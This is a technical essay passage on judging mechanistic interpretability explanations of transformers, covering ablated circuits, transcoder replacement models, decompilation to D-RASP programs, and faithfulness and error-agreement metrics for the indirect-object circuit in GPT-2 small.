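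The easiest way to run a circuit is to leave it in the network, ablate everything else and see what the network still does. This requires no new code, but the values used to replace the ablated outputs can change the score, as they did for the induction heads of Fittschen and colleagues. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post, describes the general case. If a circuit leaves out a part whose output is constant, it will probably score badly when the replacement values are zeros and well when they come from other inputs, because those values include the missing constant.

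A bigger limitation is that the parts still running are the network's own weights, so the result is more like a smaller binary than source code. A researcher could pick out the right heads and get a perfect score without knowing what any of them does.

Huang and colleagues add that a circuit of this kind usually fits only one length and layout of input. In a copying task, the token to copy next could be anywhere in the string, so a circuit drawn position by position must connect the output to every position. A program needs only one instruction to find the matching token, however long the string is.

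### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (2021) studies neurons that detect curves in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how the network builds these detectors from simpler ones, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, without training it. Fittschen and colleagues recently used the same approach to write an induction circuit by hand.

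Building a mechanism by hand is a demanding test of an explanation because the result contains no unexplained parts of the original network. If the mechanism works, the researchers' explanation was detailed enough to build it. The mechanism can still contain fitted numbers, as the induction circuit did. The main drawback is that the method takes a lot of labour, so it is hard to apply to anything much larger than a single mechanism.

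### Replacement models and error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) automated the rewriting of a much larger part of a language model. Their method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to predict what the MLPs write to the residual stream. The transcoder has a very large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at a time. The original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model.

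For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly and with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases and doesn't measure whether the replacement makes the original's mistakes.

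To study a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that its outputs exactly match the original's on that prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze each head's attention pattern and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values in the original.

This exact match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms are defined as whatever the explanation leaves out. One could "fix" a badly decompiled function in the same way by recording the right answer for one input and adding a line that adds the difference to the function's output.

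Ameisen and colleagues draw the computation as a graph of how features and input tokens influence one another and the output. The graph shows the missing part, the error terms, as nodes with arrows leading out but none leading in, because nothing in the graph explains them. *circuit-tracer*, an open tool for building such graphs, also includes error nodes.

Two scores measure how much the errors matter. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with each node weighted by how much it matters to the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt.

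The replacement score is harder to raise because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8, but after two steps only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence leads back to the prompt. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. When the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness barely changed, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, so errors can enter at more steps.

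Neither score counts the frozen attention patterns as unexplained. The graph shows what information a head moved, but not why it attended where it did. For an induction head, determining where to attend is most of the mechanism, so a graph like this would leave most of the mechanism unexplained.

### Running written descriptions

A transcoder's features still compute their values with numerical weights. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace those weights with English for one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model.

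They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the MLP, allowing 32 features to be active on any token. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, based on passages in which it was active. Next, Llama 3 8B read each description alongside a new passage and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should respond to the last token. These ratings replaced the features' real values, and the rest of Pythia ran as usual.

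With all 32,768 features rewritten from their descriptions, Pythia predicted text about as well as an early version trained on only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Setting the transcoder's output to zero harmed predictions about as much, so the descriptions provided little or no benefit. The transcoder caused some of the loss, since even with its real feature values Pythia performed like a version trained on 25 per cent of the data.

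Even this score depended on rescaling Llama's ratings, which were far too high overall. Paulo and Belrose adjusted them so that each feature had the same spread of values as in the real transcoder. This added information that the descriptions did not contain about how often and how strongly each feature responds. Without the rescaling, Pythia performed as if it had barely been trained. The transcoder also had a direct linear connection from its input to its output, which no description covered.

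Paulo and Belrose blame descriptions that are too vague about when a feature should be inactive. If Llama wrongly activated only 1 per cent of the inactive features, about 330 would be on by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. It actually activated around 20 per cent of them, or about 6,500. Vague descriptions may be the cause, but a small model like Llama 3 8B could also misapply a good description, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

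The comparison with deletion makes the result easy to interpret, because the loss alone would not have shown that the descriptions contributed almost nothing. Anyone who replaces part of a network with an explanation should also report what happens when that part is deleted.

### Earlier programs for special transformers

An explanation written as a program would not need a language model to interpret it. Before Huang and colleagues' work, researchers had extracted programs mainly from transformers chosen to make extraction easier.

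Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers in which each attention head could read only one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for the values it copied. Each head also had to attend to a single position and write its result to a separate part of the residual stream. After training, a fixed procedure converted the weights into a Python program with identical behaviour, which a programmer could pause and inspect with an ordinary debugger. The method works only on networks trained under these restrictions.

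Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled each into a transformer, and trained another network to recover the programs from the weights. On new examples, 91 per cent of its outputs compiled and 73 per cent behaved like the original program, but only 26 per cent were identical to it. One output replaced an absolute-value function with one that turned negative numbers into zero. This looked wrong but made no difference, because the function never received a negative number.

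The authors do not expect the decompiler to work unchanged on ordinary trained networks, because their weights are dense and messy, while compiled weights are sparse and regular. They also say its output is not human-readable, since a person can need several minutes to work out what a program of 5 to 12 lines does.

### The four operations of D-RASP

Huang and colleagues decompile transformers trained in the ordinary way. The models are small versions of GPT-2 with up to four layers, each trained on one task, such as sorting a list. The decompiled programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP.

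A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for the rest. `pos` encodes the position's number in the same way. The program builds everything else with four operations.

`select` scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one. It takes a query variable $q$, a key variable $k$ and a matrix $A$, and gives positions $i$ and $s$ the score

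$$\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^\top A\, k(s)$$

`aggregate` turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average a variable $w$ over the current position and all earlier ones:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{\alpha(i,t)}}\, w(s)$$

If there are several `select` scores, `aggregate` adds them first. If there are none, every position gets the same weight.

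`element_wise_op` applies a function to the variables at one position, as an MLP does. `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines to make its prediction.

Leaving aside start and end markers, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying a string without repeated tokens begins like this:

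```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
```

The explanation is now code that anyone can run. The first two lines perform the function of the previous-token head, and the next two perform that of the induction head.

### An exact translation and its assumption

The method first translates the whole transformer into D-RASP, without trying to simplify it. The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the stream at position $i$ is

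$$h(i) = E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)$$

where the matrices $E$ and $P$ hold the vectors the model has learned for tokens and positions. An attention head scores a pair of positions by computing $h(i)^\top Q^\top K\, h(s)$, with its own matrices $Q$ and $K$. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each way of pairing tokens and positions. The token-token term, for instance, is

$$\text{token}(i)^\top \,(E^\top Q^\top K E)\; \text{token}(s)$$

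The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token, and each entry gives how strongly one token attends to another. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ mean little to a reader separately, but a reader can look up "b" in this table. Each term becomes a `select` line. The head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become two `aggregate` lines.

Layer normalisation gets in the way. Before each head and MLP, a transformer subtracts the vector's average and divides by its standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector at once, so one can't process the terms of the sum separately and add the results. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor:

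$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Their proof of exact equivalence covers only networks in which this replacement changes nothing. In real networks it nearly always changes something, so they fit the constants to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original ones. They cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models work with constant divisors with little loss in performance. That is encouraging, but fine-tuning also changes the model, so it is no longer quite the network to be explained.

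### From 16,201,616 lines to 3

One task is to find the most frequent character in a string. A model with one layer and four heads starts with two variables, so each head needs four `select` lines and two `aggregate` lines, for a total of 24 lines. The `aggregate` lines add eight variables, bringing the total to ten. The method then gives each variable its own `element_wise_op`, which adds 10 lines and 10 variables, and writes a `project` line for each of the 20 variables. With one line for a constant and one for the final prediction, the program has 24 + 10 + 20 + 2 = 56 lines.

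Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every head must compare every variable with every other. In a four-layer model, the last layer starts with 2,000 variables and needs 4 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16 million `select` lines. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines. Both totals assume that each MLP is split into one function per variable, which is an approximation. The exact translation leaves each MLP whole, and the same counting method gives 38 and 331,700 lines.

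Nobody has to write these programs by hand. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection in the transformer. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training penalizes both open gates and differences between the pruned model's predictions and the original's. It starts with connections between whole components, where closing one gate can remove a huge number of lines from the program, and later prunes individual paths and pairs of variables.

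For the most-frequent-character task, both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program shrink to these three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "a b b c b", preceded by a start marker and followed by a separator. At the separator, the first line averages all seven tokens with equal weight, giving 3/7 for "b" and 1/7 each for "a", "c" and the two markers. The second line ignores the markers and multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 to get its output score. "b" scores about 4,286, while "a" and "c" each score about 1,429, so the third line predicts "b" with near certainty. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string, which fits the finding that these models still work on strings much longer than those they were trained on.

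The program also describes the algorithm without tying it to a location in the network. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer models from different random starting points. Pruning them left seven different sets of connections, but all ten yielded the same program.

### Accuracy against length

Huang and colleagues judge success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction. On tasks with longer answers, the two must agree at every scored position, so if one token differs in a copied string of 100, the whole string counts as a mismatch. They vary the pressure to close gates and plot match accuracy against the number of lines in the program. A decompilation succeeds if any program on this curve reaches 90 per cent, and they choose the shortest that does.

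They say they chose the 90 per cent threshold by common sense, and the results don't seem very sensitive to how heavily they prune. For 10 of the 21 models, every pruning run that passed gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, every passing run kept either all the connections in the published version or only some of them. This is reassuring about the search, but it doesn't show how a threshold of, say, 99 per cent would have changed the results.

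### Replacing matrices with named operations

A pruned program still contains matrices and functions taken from the network. Huang and colleagues try to replace these with primitives, which are named operations from a small library. For instance, `k==q` selects matching tokens, `k==q-1` selects the previous position, and "harden" turns the largest entry in a list into 1 and the rest into 0.

Primitives replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The remaining operations keep numerical contents that a person has to interpret from heatmaps or sample inputs.

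For this reason, line count can be a misleading measure of a program's size. One nine-line program copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. It uses a variable with an entry for each of the at least 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences of three tokens. A single `select` line compares this variable with itself, producing a matrix with more than 16 million entries. The entries follow a pattern simple enough to describe in a sentence, but the line count would be the same if they followed no pattern.

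The five-line sorting program shows that a part can have a good description and still be unexplained. Its `select` line favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and its MLP operation, according to the paper, hardens the result to pick the next number. However, the library's harden operation did not match the MLP well enough to replace it, possibly because the MLP also has to signal the end of the list when no larger number remains. The program that passed the test therefore contains the MLP itself rather than the description of it, much as decompiled code can contain embedded machine instructions.

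Fitted parts also contribute to the scores. They include the constants behind the closed gates, a learned offset for each component, the constants for layer normalisation, and new single-input MLPs trained to replace the old ones. For balanced brackets nested up to 12 deep, match accuracy was just below 90 per cent after the first stage of pruning. It later rose above 90 per cent even though the program was getting smaller, probably because of refitting.

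The last adjustment is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues tidy the remaining matrices by training them to contain more zeros and whole numbers while keeping the program good at the original task. This rewards the program for correct answers even when the network gets them wrong. They stop if match accuracy falls too far, which limits the effect, but the network's own outputs would be a better target. Fitting a randomly pruned program of the same length in the same way would also show how much of the match fitting can produce without the right structure.

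### Results by task and language

The models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model "generalises" if it is at least 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks had at least one model that generalised. The table gives one published program for each of these tasks, except counting, which has two.

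| Task | Lines | Match after pruning | Match after adding primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common of two bits | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent character (four layers) | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 92% | 94% |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings (four layers) | 7 | 97% | 97% |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 9 | 94% | 91% |
| Copy in reverse (four layers) | 9 | 97% | 98% |
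| Count from one number to another | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| The same, with a different model | 11 | 94% | 86% |

Average match accuracy across all the decompiled models was 95 per cent both before and after the primitives were added, but some programs became less accurate. The second counting program fell from 94 to 86 per cent, and the program from a two-layer model for the interleaved strings fell from 92 to 80 per cent. Both ended below the threshold for success. In each case the earlier version, which passed, is harder to read than the version the paper presents.

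The three remaining tasks were copying strings with repeated tokens, adding binary numbers and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. No model generalised on any of them, and the method failed on all three.

For the formal languages, each model reads a string and predicts which symbols could legally come next.

| Strings in the language | Did the model generalise? | Did decompilation succeed? |
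|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | Yes | Yes |
| "10" repeated | Yes | Yes |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | Yes | Yes |
| Some a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's | Yes | Yes |
| One d, with a's and b's before it and b's and c's after | Yes | Yes |
| An even number of a's | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced brackets up to 2, 4 or 12 deep (three languages) | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced brackets up to 3 deep | Yes | No |
| A multiple of four a's | Yes | No |
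| "abab" repeated | Yes | No |
| No three 0s in a row | Yes | No |
| 0s, 1s and 2s, where the last symbol other than 2 is 0 | Yes | No |
| Three other languages | No | No |

Some of the nine successes were easy. The program for strings of 1s is a single line that always makes the same prediction. The programs for "10" repeated and for the a-to-e strings only look up which symbols can follow the current one.

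The program for brackets nested up to four deep is more impressive. It has four lines and starts by averaging all the tokens so far, as the most-frequent-character program does. Averaging loses the length of the string, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share of the tokens can serve as a unit for counting. A second line, which is still an MLP from the network, compares the shares. It allows another opening bracket if the number of unclosed ones is less than four times the number of start markers, and allows the string to end only if none is unclosed.

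### What a failed decompilation means

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues therefore interpret their failures on models that don't generalise as a sign that those models contain no short program.

Good evidence supports this. In the main comparison of algorithmic tasks, the method worked on all the models that generalised and none of the others. Layer normalisation does not fully explain the failures, because most of the non-generalising models still needed a large share of their connections when Huang and colleagues kept the original normalisation and only pruned connections. The failure on the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is 0 also fits the theory, because a closely related version of RASP provably cannot express it.

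But the five failures on languages where the models did generalise all involved layer normalisation, which suggests that the method was at fault. The clearest case is the bracket languages, where the method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, even though the model for depth 3 had only one layer and one head and made no errors at any length tested. A short program for depth 3 exists, since changing the limit in the program for depth 4 produces one. The network might solve the problem another way, but it seems more likely that the method missed a simple algorithm.

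Huang and colleagues also found a weaker match between generalising and being decompilable when they trained ten models for each of the eight tasks, from different random starting points. For the interleaved strings, they decompiled two models, although none of the ten generalised. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised, but they could decompile only seven. For reverse copying, they decompiled nine models, of which at most eight generalised. At least six of the 80 models therefore had one property without the other.

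In another experiment, they took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required the programs to match them only on short inputs. Decompilation then worked for three of the six. It had originally failed for those three because the programs had to reproduce erratic behaviour on long inputs, and the models did have simpler mechanisms for the inputs they could handle. Decompilation still failed almost completely for the other three, which supports the view that some networks get the right answers in a complicated way.

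A half-trained copying model shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. At training step 1,400, it copied 99.9 per cent of short strings correctly, 99.2 per cent of medium ones and 81.0 per cent of long ones, or about 93 per cent overall. The induction-head program is short and always copies correctly, so it would agree with the model on at least 93 per cent of inputs and pass the 90 per cent test. Yet the method found nothing. It looks only for programs it can reach by simplifying the network's own computation. The model may not yet have had a clean induction head, or it may have had one that stopped working when a constant replaced the divisor in layer normalisation.

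Researchers could run the method on networks that they know contain a short program, to measure how often the method itself causes a failure. Until they do, failures at the layer-normalisation step should count least as evidence about the network.

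## Compare the explanation's outputs with the network's

Once an explanation can be run as a program, an evaluator can give it and the network the same inputs and compare their outputs, as engineers do with decompiled code. For a circuit, the result depends on the range of inputs, what replaces the ablated signals, and how agreement is measured. The evaluator also has to test on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices about ablation alone, and the seven earlier studies it compares each made a different combination of them.

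### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model uses this circuit to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

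One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that seem to carry out this rule. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before, with help from some induction heads. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which take over if someone ablates the main ones.

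The circuit keeps each head only at the position where it performs its function, which leaves 1.1 per cent of all head-position pairs. But it also keeps every MLP, and the network can't do the task without the later MLPs. Part of any score for this circuit therefore comes from components that nobody has explained.

### Fix the inputs

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Half the prompts mention the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John", called ABBA), and half mention the subject first (BABA). GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 per cent for the same model on the same task. An evaluator therefore has to say how the prompts were made and what counts as an answer. For example, a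 network that ranks "Mary" above "John" but "the" above both is right if only the two names are compared, but wrong if the top-ranked token has to be the right name.

The network makes few mistakes on this task, so Wang and colleagues used their explanation to produce more. If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more mistakes. They added a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", to the middle of the prompt so that each name appeared twice. The network then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about the subject instead, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence for the explanation because it predicted where the network would fail, although the researchers admit that someone could have found such prompts without it.

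### Replace the missing signals

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual options for ablation.

| Kind of ablation | What replaces a component's signal |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros |
| Mean | The component's average output over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample | Its output on a different prompt |
| Optimal | A constant trained to do the least damage to the network's performance |
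| Noise | Its output after random noise has corrupted the input vectors |

Replacing activations with zeros can remove a constant that later parts of the network need, as in Fittschen and colleagues' induction circuit, so Wang and colleagues used averages instead. They took the averages over "ABC prompts", which use the same templates as the IOI prompts but with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average preserves whatever all ABC prompts share, including the fact that a name should come next, and removes any sign of which name occurs twice. Averaging over the IOI prompts would also have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one.

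The choice of replacement also changes the task that a circuit has to perform. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the parts that work out that a name should come next, whereas under mean ablation it only has to pick the right name. Miller and colleagues showed this effect with a tiny transformer that Tracr had compiled from a known program for computing the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but makes no difference under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

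Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this transformer with resample ablation, or an approximation to it, but had compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation. All three methods therefore seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the circuit needed under resample ablation, all three methods had recovered it perfectly.

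The IOI circuit scored 87 per cent on Wang and colleagues' own test. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced averages with resampled values and when they ablated heads at every position. Scores rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. The median was well over 100 per cent when they ablated connections at specific positions, which was the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed.

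Zero ablation seems to be the least dependable choice. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one model, a comparison set of heads scored well when everything else was set to zero, even though removing those heads did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. Mean and resample ablation are better defaults, but if an evaluator reports only one, readers don't know the result under the other.

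### Choose a measure

The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's:

$$m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the IOI prompts and the circuit averages 3.10, which is where the figure of 87 per cent comes from. Most later studies also subtract whatever remains when the whole network has been ablated. The normalised faithfulness score, in the form that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives, is in effect

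$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$, $m(C)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are the average scores of the full network, the circuit and the fully ablated network. A circuit scores 1 if its average matches the network's and 0 if it does no better than ablating everything.

The score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48 on one type of sentence. A circuit that scores this high is a poor copy of the network, because it favours one answer far more strongly than the network does.

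KL divergence compares the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to every token $t$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t)\,\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the network and the circuit give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Unlike the logit difference, it doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it seems well suited to measuring fidelity. But its size doesn't reliably show whether the most likely token has changed. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the network gives them 51 and 49 per cent and the circuit gives them 49 and 51, the divergence is 0.0008, although the most likely token is different. If the network gives 99 and 1 and the circuit gives 80 and 20, the divergence is 0.18, although the most likely token is the same.

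Exact answer agreement measures how often the circuit and the network give the same answer. It doesn't account for their confidence, so it is best reported alongside one of the other measures.

### Ablate the circuit too

All these measures show how well the circuit works alone, but not how much the network relies on it, because other components may be able to do the same job. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, which is how they discovered the backup heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures the network's reliance on a circuit with a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component.

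Wang and colleagues also tested completeness more strictly by ablating some of the circuit's heads in both the circuit and the full network, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. Yet it failed the completeness test when they ablated whole classes of heads or random sets. The full circuit passed those versions of the test but failed when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and network differ most. With the worst set ablated, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the network's original logit difference.

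### Test on held-out inputs

Researchers choose a circuit because it does well on some set of prompts, so its score on those prompts is likely to be too high. They need separate sets of prompts for finding the circuit, choosing its size and settings, and running the final test. When prompts are generated, using different sentences in each set may not separate the sets enough. In one experiment with the IOI circuit, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) split training from validation prompts by pairs of names, so that the search could not benefit from quirks of a particular pair.

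Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size is a useful test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit did better than all 100. The test is easy to pass, but a circuit that fails it needs no further testing.

### How an average hides failures

If the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5, both average 2.05. The circuit therefore recovers 100 per cent of the network's average performance, even though it is wrong on both prompts. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 90 and 500 per cent, which average 295 per cent.

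Miller and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI circuit. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method of comparing the averages. On some prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the network's logit difference, presumably because that difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

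Agreement on answers can mislead in the same way. Suppose a network is right on 990 of 1,000 prompts. A circuit gives the same answer as the network on 980 of those 990, but on only 1 of the 10 that the network gets wrong. The circuit's overall agreement is 98.1 per cent, but its agreement on the network's errors is only 10 per cent. A list of the right answers would have higher overall agreement, at 99.0 per cent, even though it explains nothing about the network.

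Zhang and colleagues therefore report two figures. If $y$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the network's and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's, then

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

The first is correct agreement and the second is error agreement. When there are more than two possible answers, error agreement requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the network.

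Error agreement is informative only if correct agreement is also high. On a task with two options, a circuit that answered at random would reproduce half of the network's mistakes, but only half of its correct answers. Error agreement also requires a reasonable number of mistakes, because with only ten, a single prompt changes it by ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues left out two benchmark tasks because the test sets contained only seven and five errors.

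### Circuits that correct the network

GPT-2 small made mistakes on 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds of circuit found by automatic methods on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the network got right. These are the results under mean ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
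|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-made circuit gives the right answer on about 85 per cent of the prompts that the network gets wrong. Even the best circuit in the table, which keeps about a fifth of the network's connections, reproduces fewer than half of the network's errors. The three automatic methods were designed to match the network's full output probabilities, including on the prompts it gets wrong, so their circuits' failure to reproduce the errors isn't due to selecting only for right answers.

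Decompiled code also has to keep the original's bugs. If a program reads one item past the end of a list, an analyst looking for security flaws needs decompiled code that does the same. A decompiler that silently fixed the bug would misrepresent the original. The IOI rule stated in words has this fault. "Output the name that isn't repeated" is always right, so it agrees with the network on the 99.1 per cent of test prompts the network gets right and reproduces none of its mistakes.

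Zhang and colleagues considered some possible reasons why circuits reproduce a network's wrong answers less well than its right ones. The gap does not seem to arise only because mistakes are rare and give the search few examples to use. When Gemma-2, a language model from Google, answered multiple-choice science questions, 38.4 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1 per cent of the connections still reproduced 80.3 per cent of the right answers and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

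The gap may also arise because mistakes tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. To check, the researchers compared errors with right answers that the network had chosen by a similar margin. This removed the gap in some cases. With Llama-3.1 on the harder set of science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the connections preserved 80.0 per cent of all right answers but only 46.7 per cent of the close ones, below its error agreement of 54.9 per cent. On IOI the gap shrank for some circuits but never closed. Under mean ablation, EAP-IG's gap fell from 57.4 to 39.5 points. The hand-made circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of the close right answers and only 14.8 per cent of the matching errors.

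A circuit can reproduce a network's errors about as often as its right answers. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the network's errors and 65.6 per cent of its right answers.

Scores that summarise circuits of many sizes can hide failures in the small ones. Two common scores are CPR, the area under a graph of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD, the area between that graph and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma-2 on the harder science questions, CPR was 1.00 and CMD was 0.05, which look excellent. But circuits with at least half of the network's connections take up half of the graph's width, while those with 1 per cent or less take up only a hundredth, so a failure at 1 per cent, where a circuit might be small enough to understand, hardly affects either score.

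### Recovering the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the hand-made circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, for ones that would reproduce more mistakes without losing many right answers. They chose 63 and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors. Error agreement rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while correct agreement fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent.

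The larger circuit matched 137 more of the network's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6 to 98.7 per cent. That figure alone shows almost none of the improvement in matching errors.

Adding more heads will usually help a little, so the researchers also tried random additions with a similar structure, and the best reached 41.3 per cent. They then shifted the original circuit's outputs towards the wrong name until its correct agreement matched the repaired circuit's, which reached 20.4 per cent. The 63 additions therefore do much more than make the circuit larger or more prone to error. The improvement was smaller under resample ablation, from 40.9 to 60.9 per cent.

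Some of the information missing from the circuit was about the object being given. One of the prompts is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the network completes with "Courtney". The added heads carry information about "bone" that changes how the S-inhibition heads work, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues gave the added heads the information they would have received from the word "snack", the right answer returned on 107 of the 137 prompts. The three-step rule doesn't mention the object, so checking only right answers would not have shown that the object matters.

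The repair enlarged the circuit from 26 combinations of head and position to 89. The loss of right answers was also larger on a second set of 5,200 prompts, at 0.85 percentage points, above the researchers' half-point limit. Simpler remedies reduced accuracy more. Giving mistakes half of the total weight during an ACDC search raised average error agreement from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered correct agreement from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

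### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

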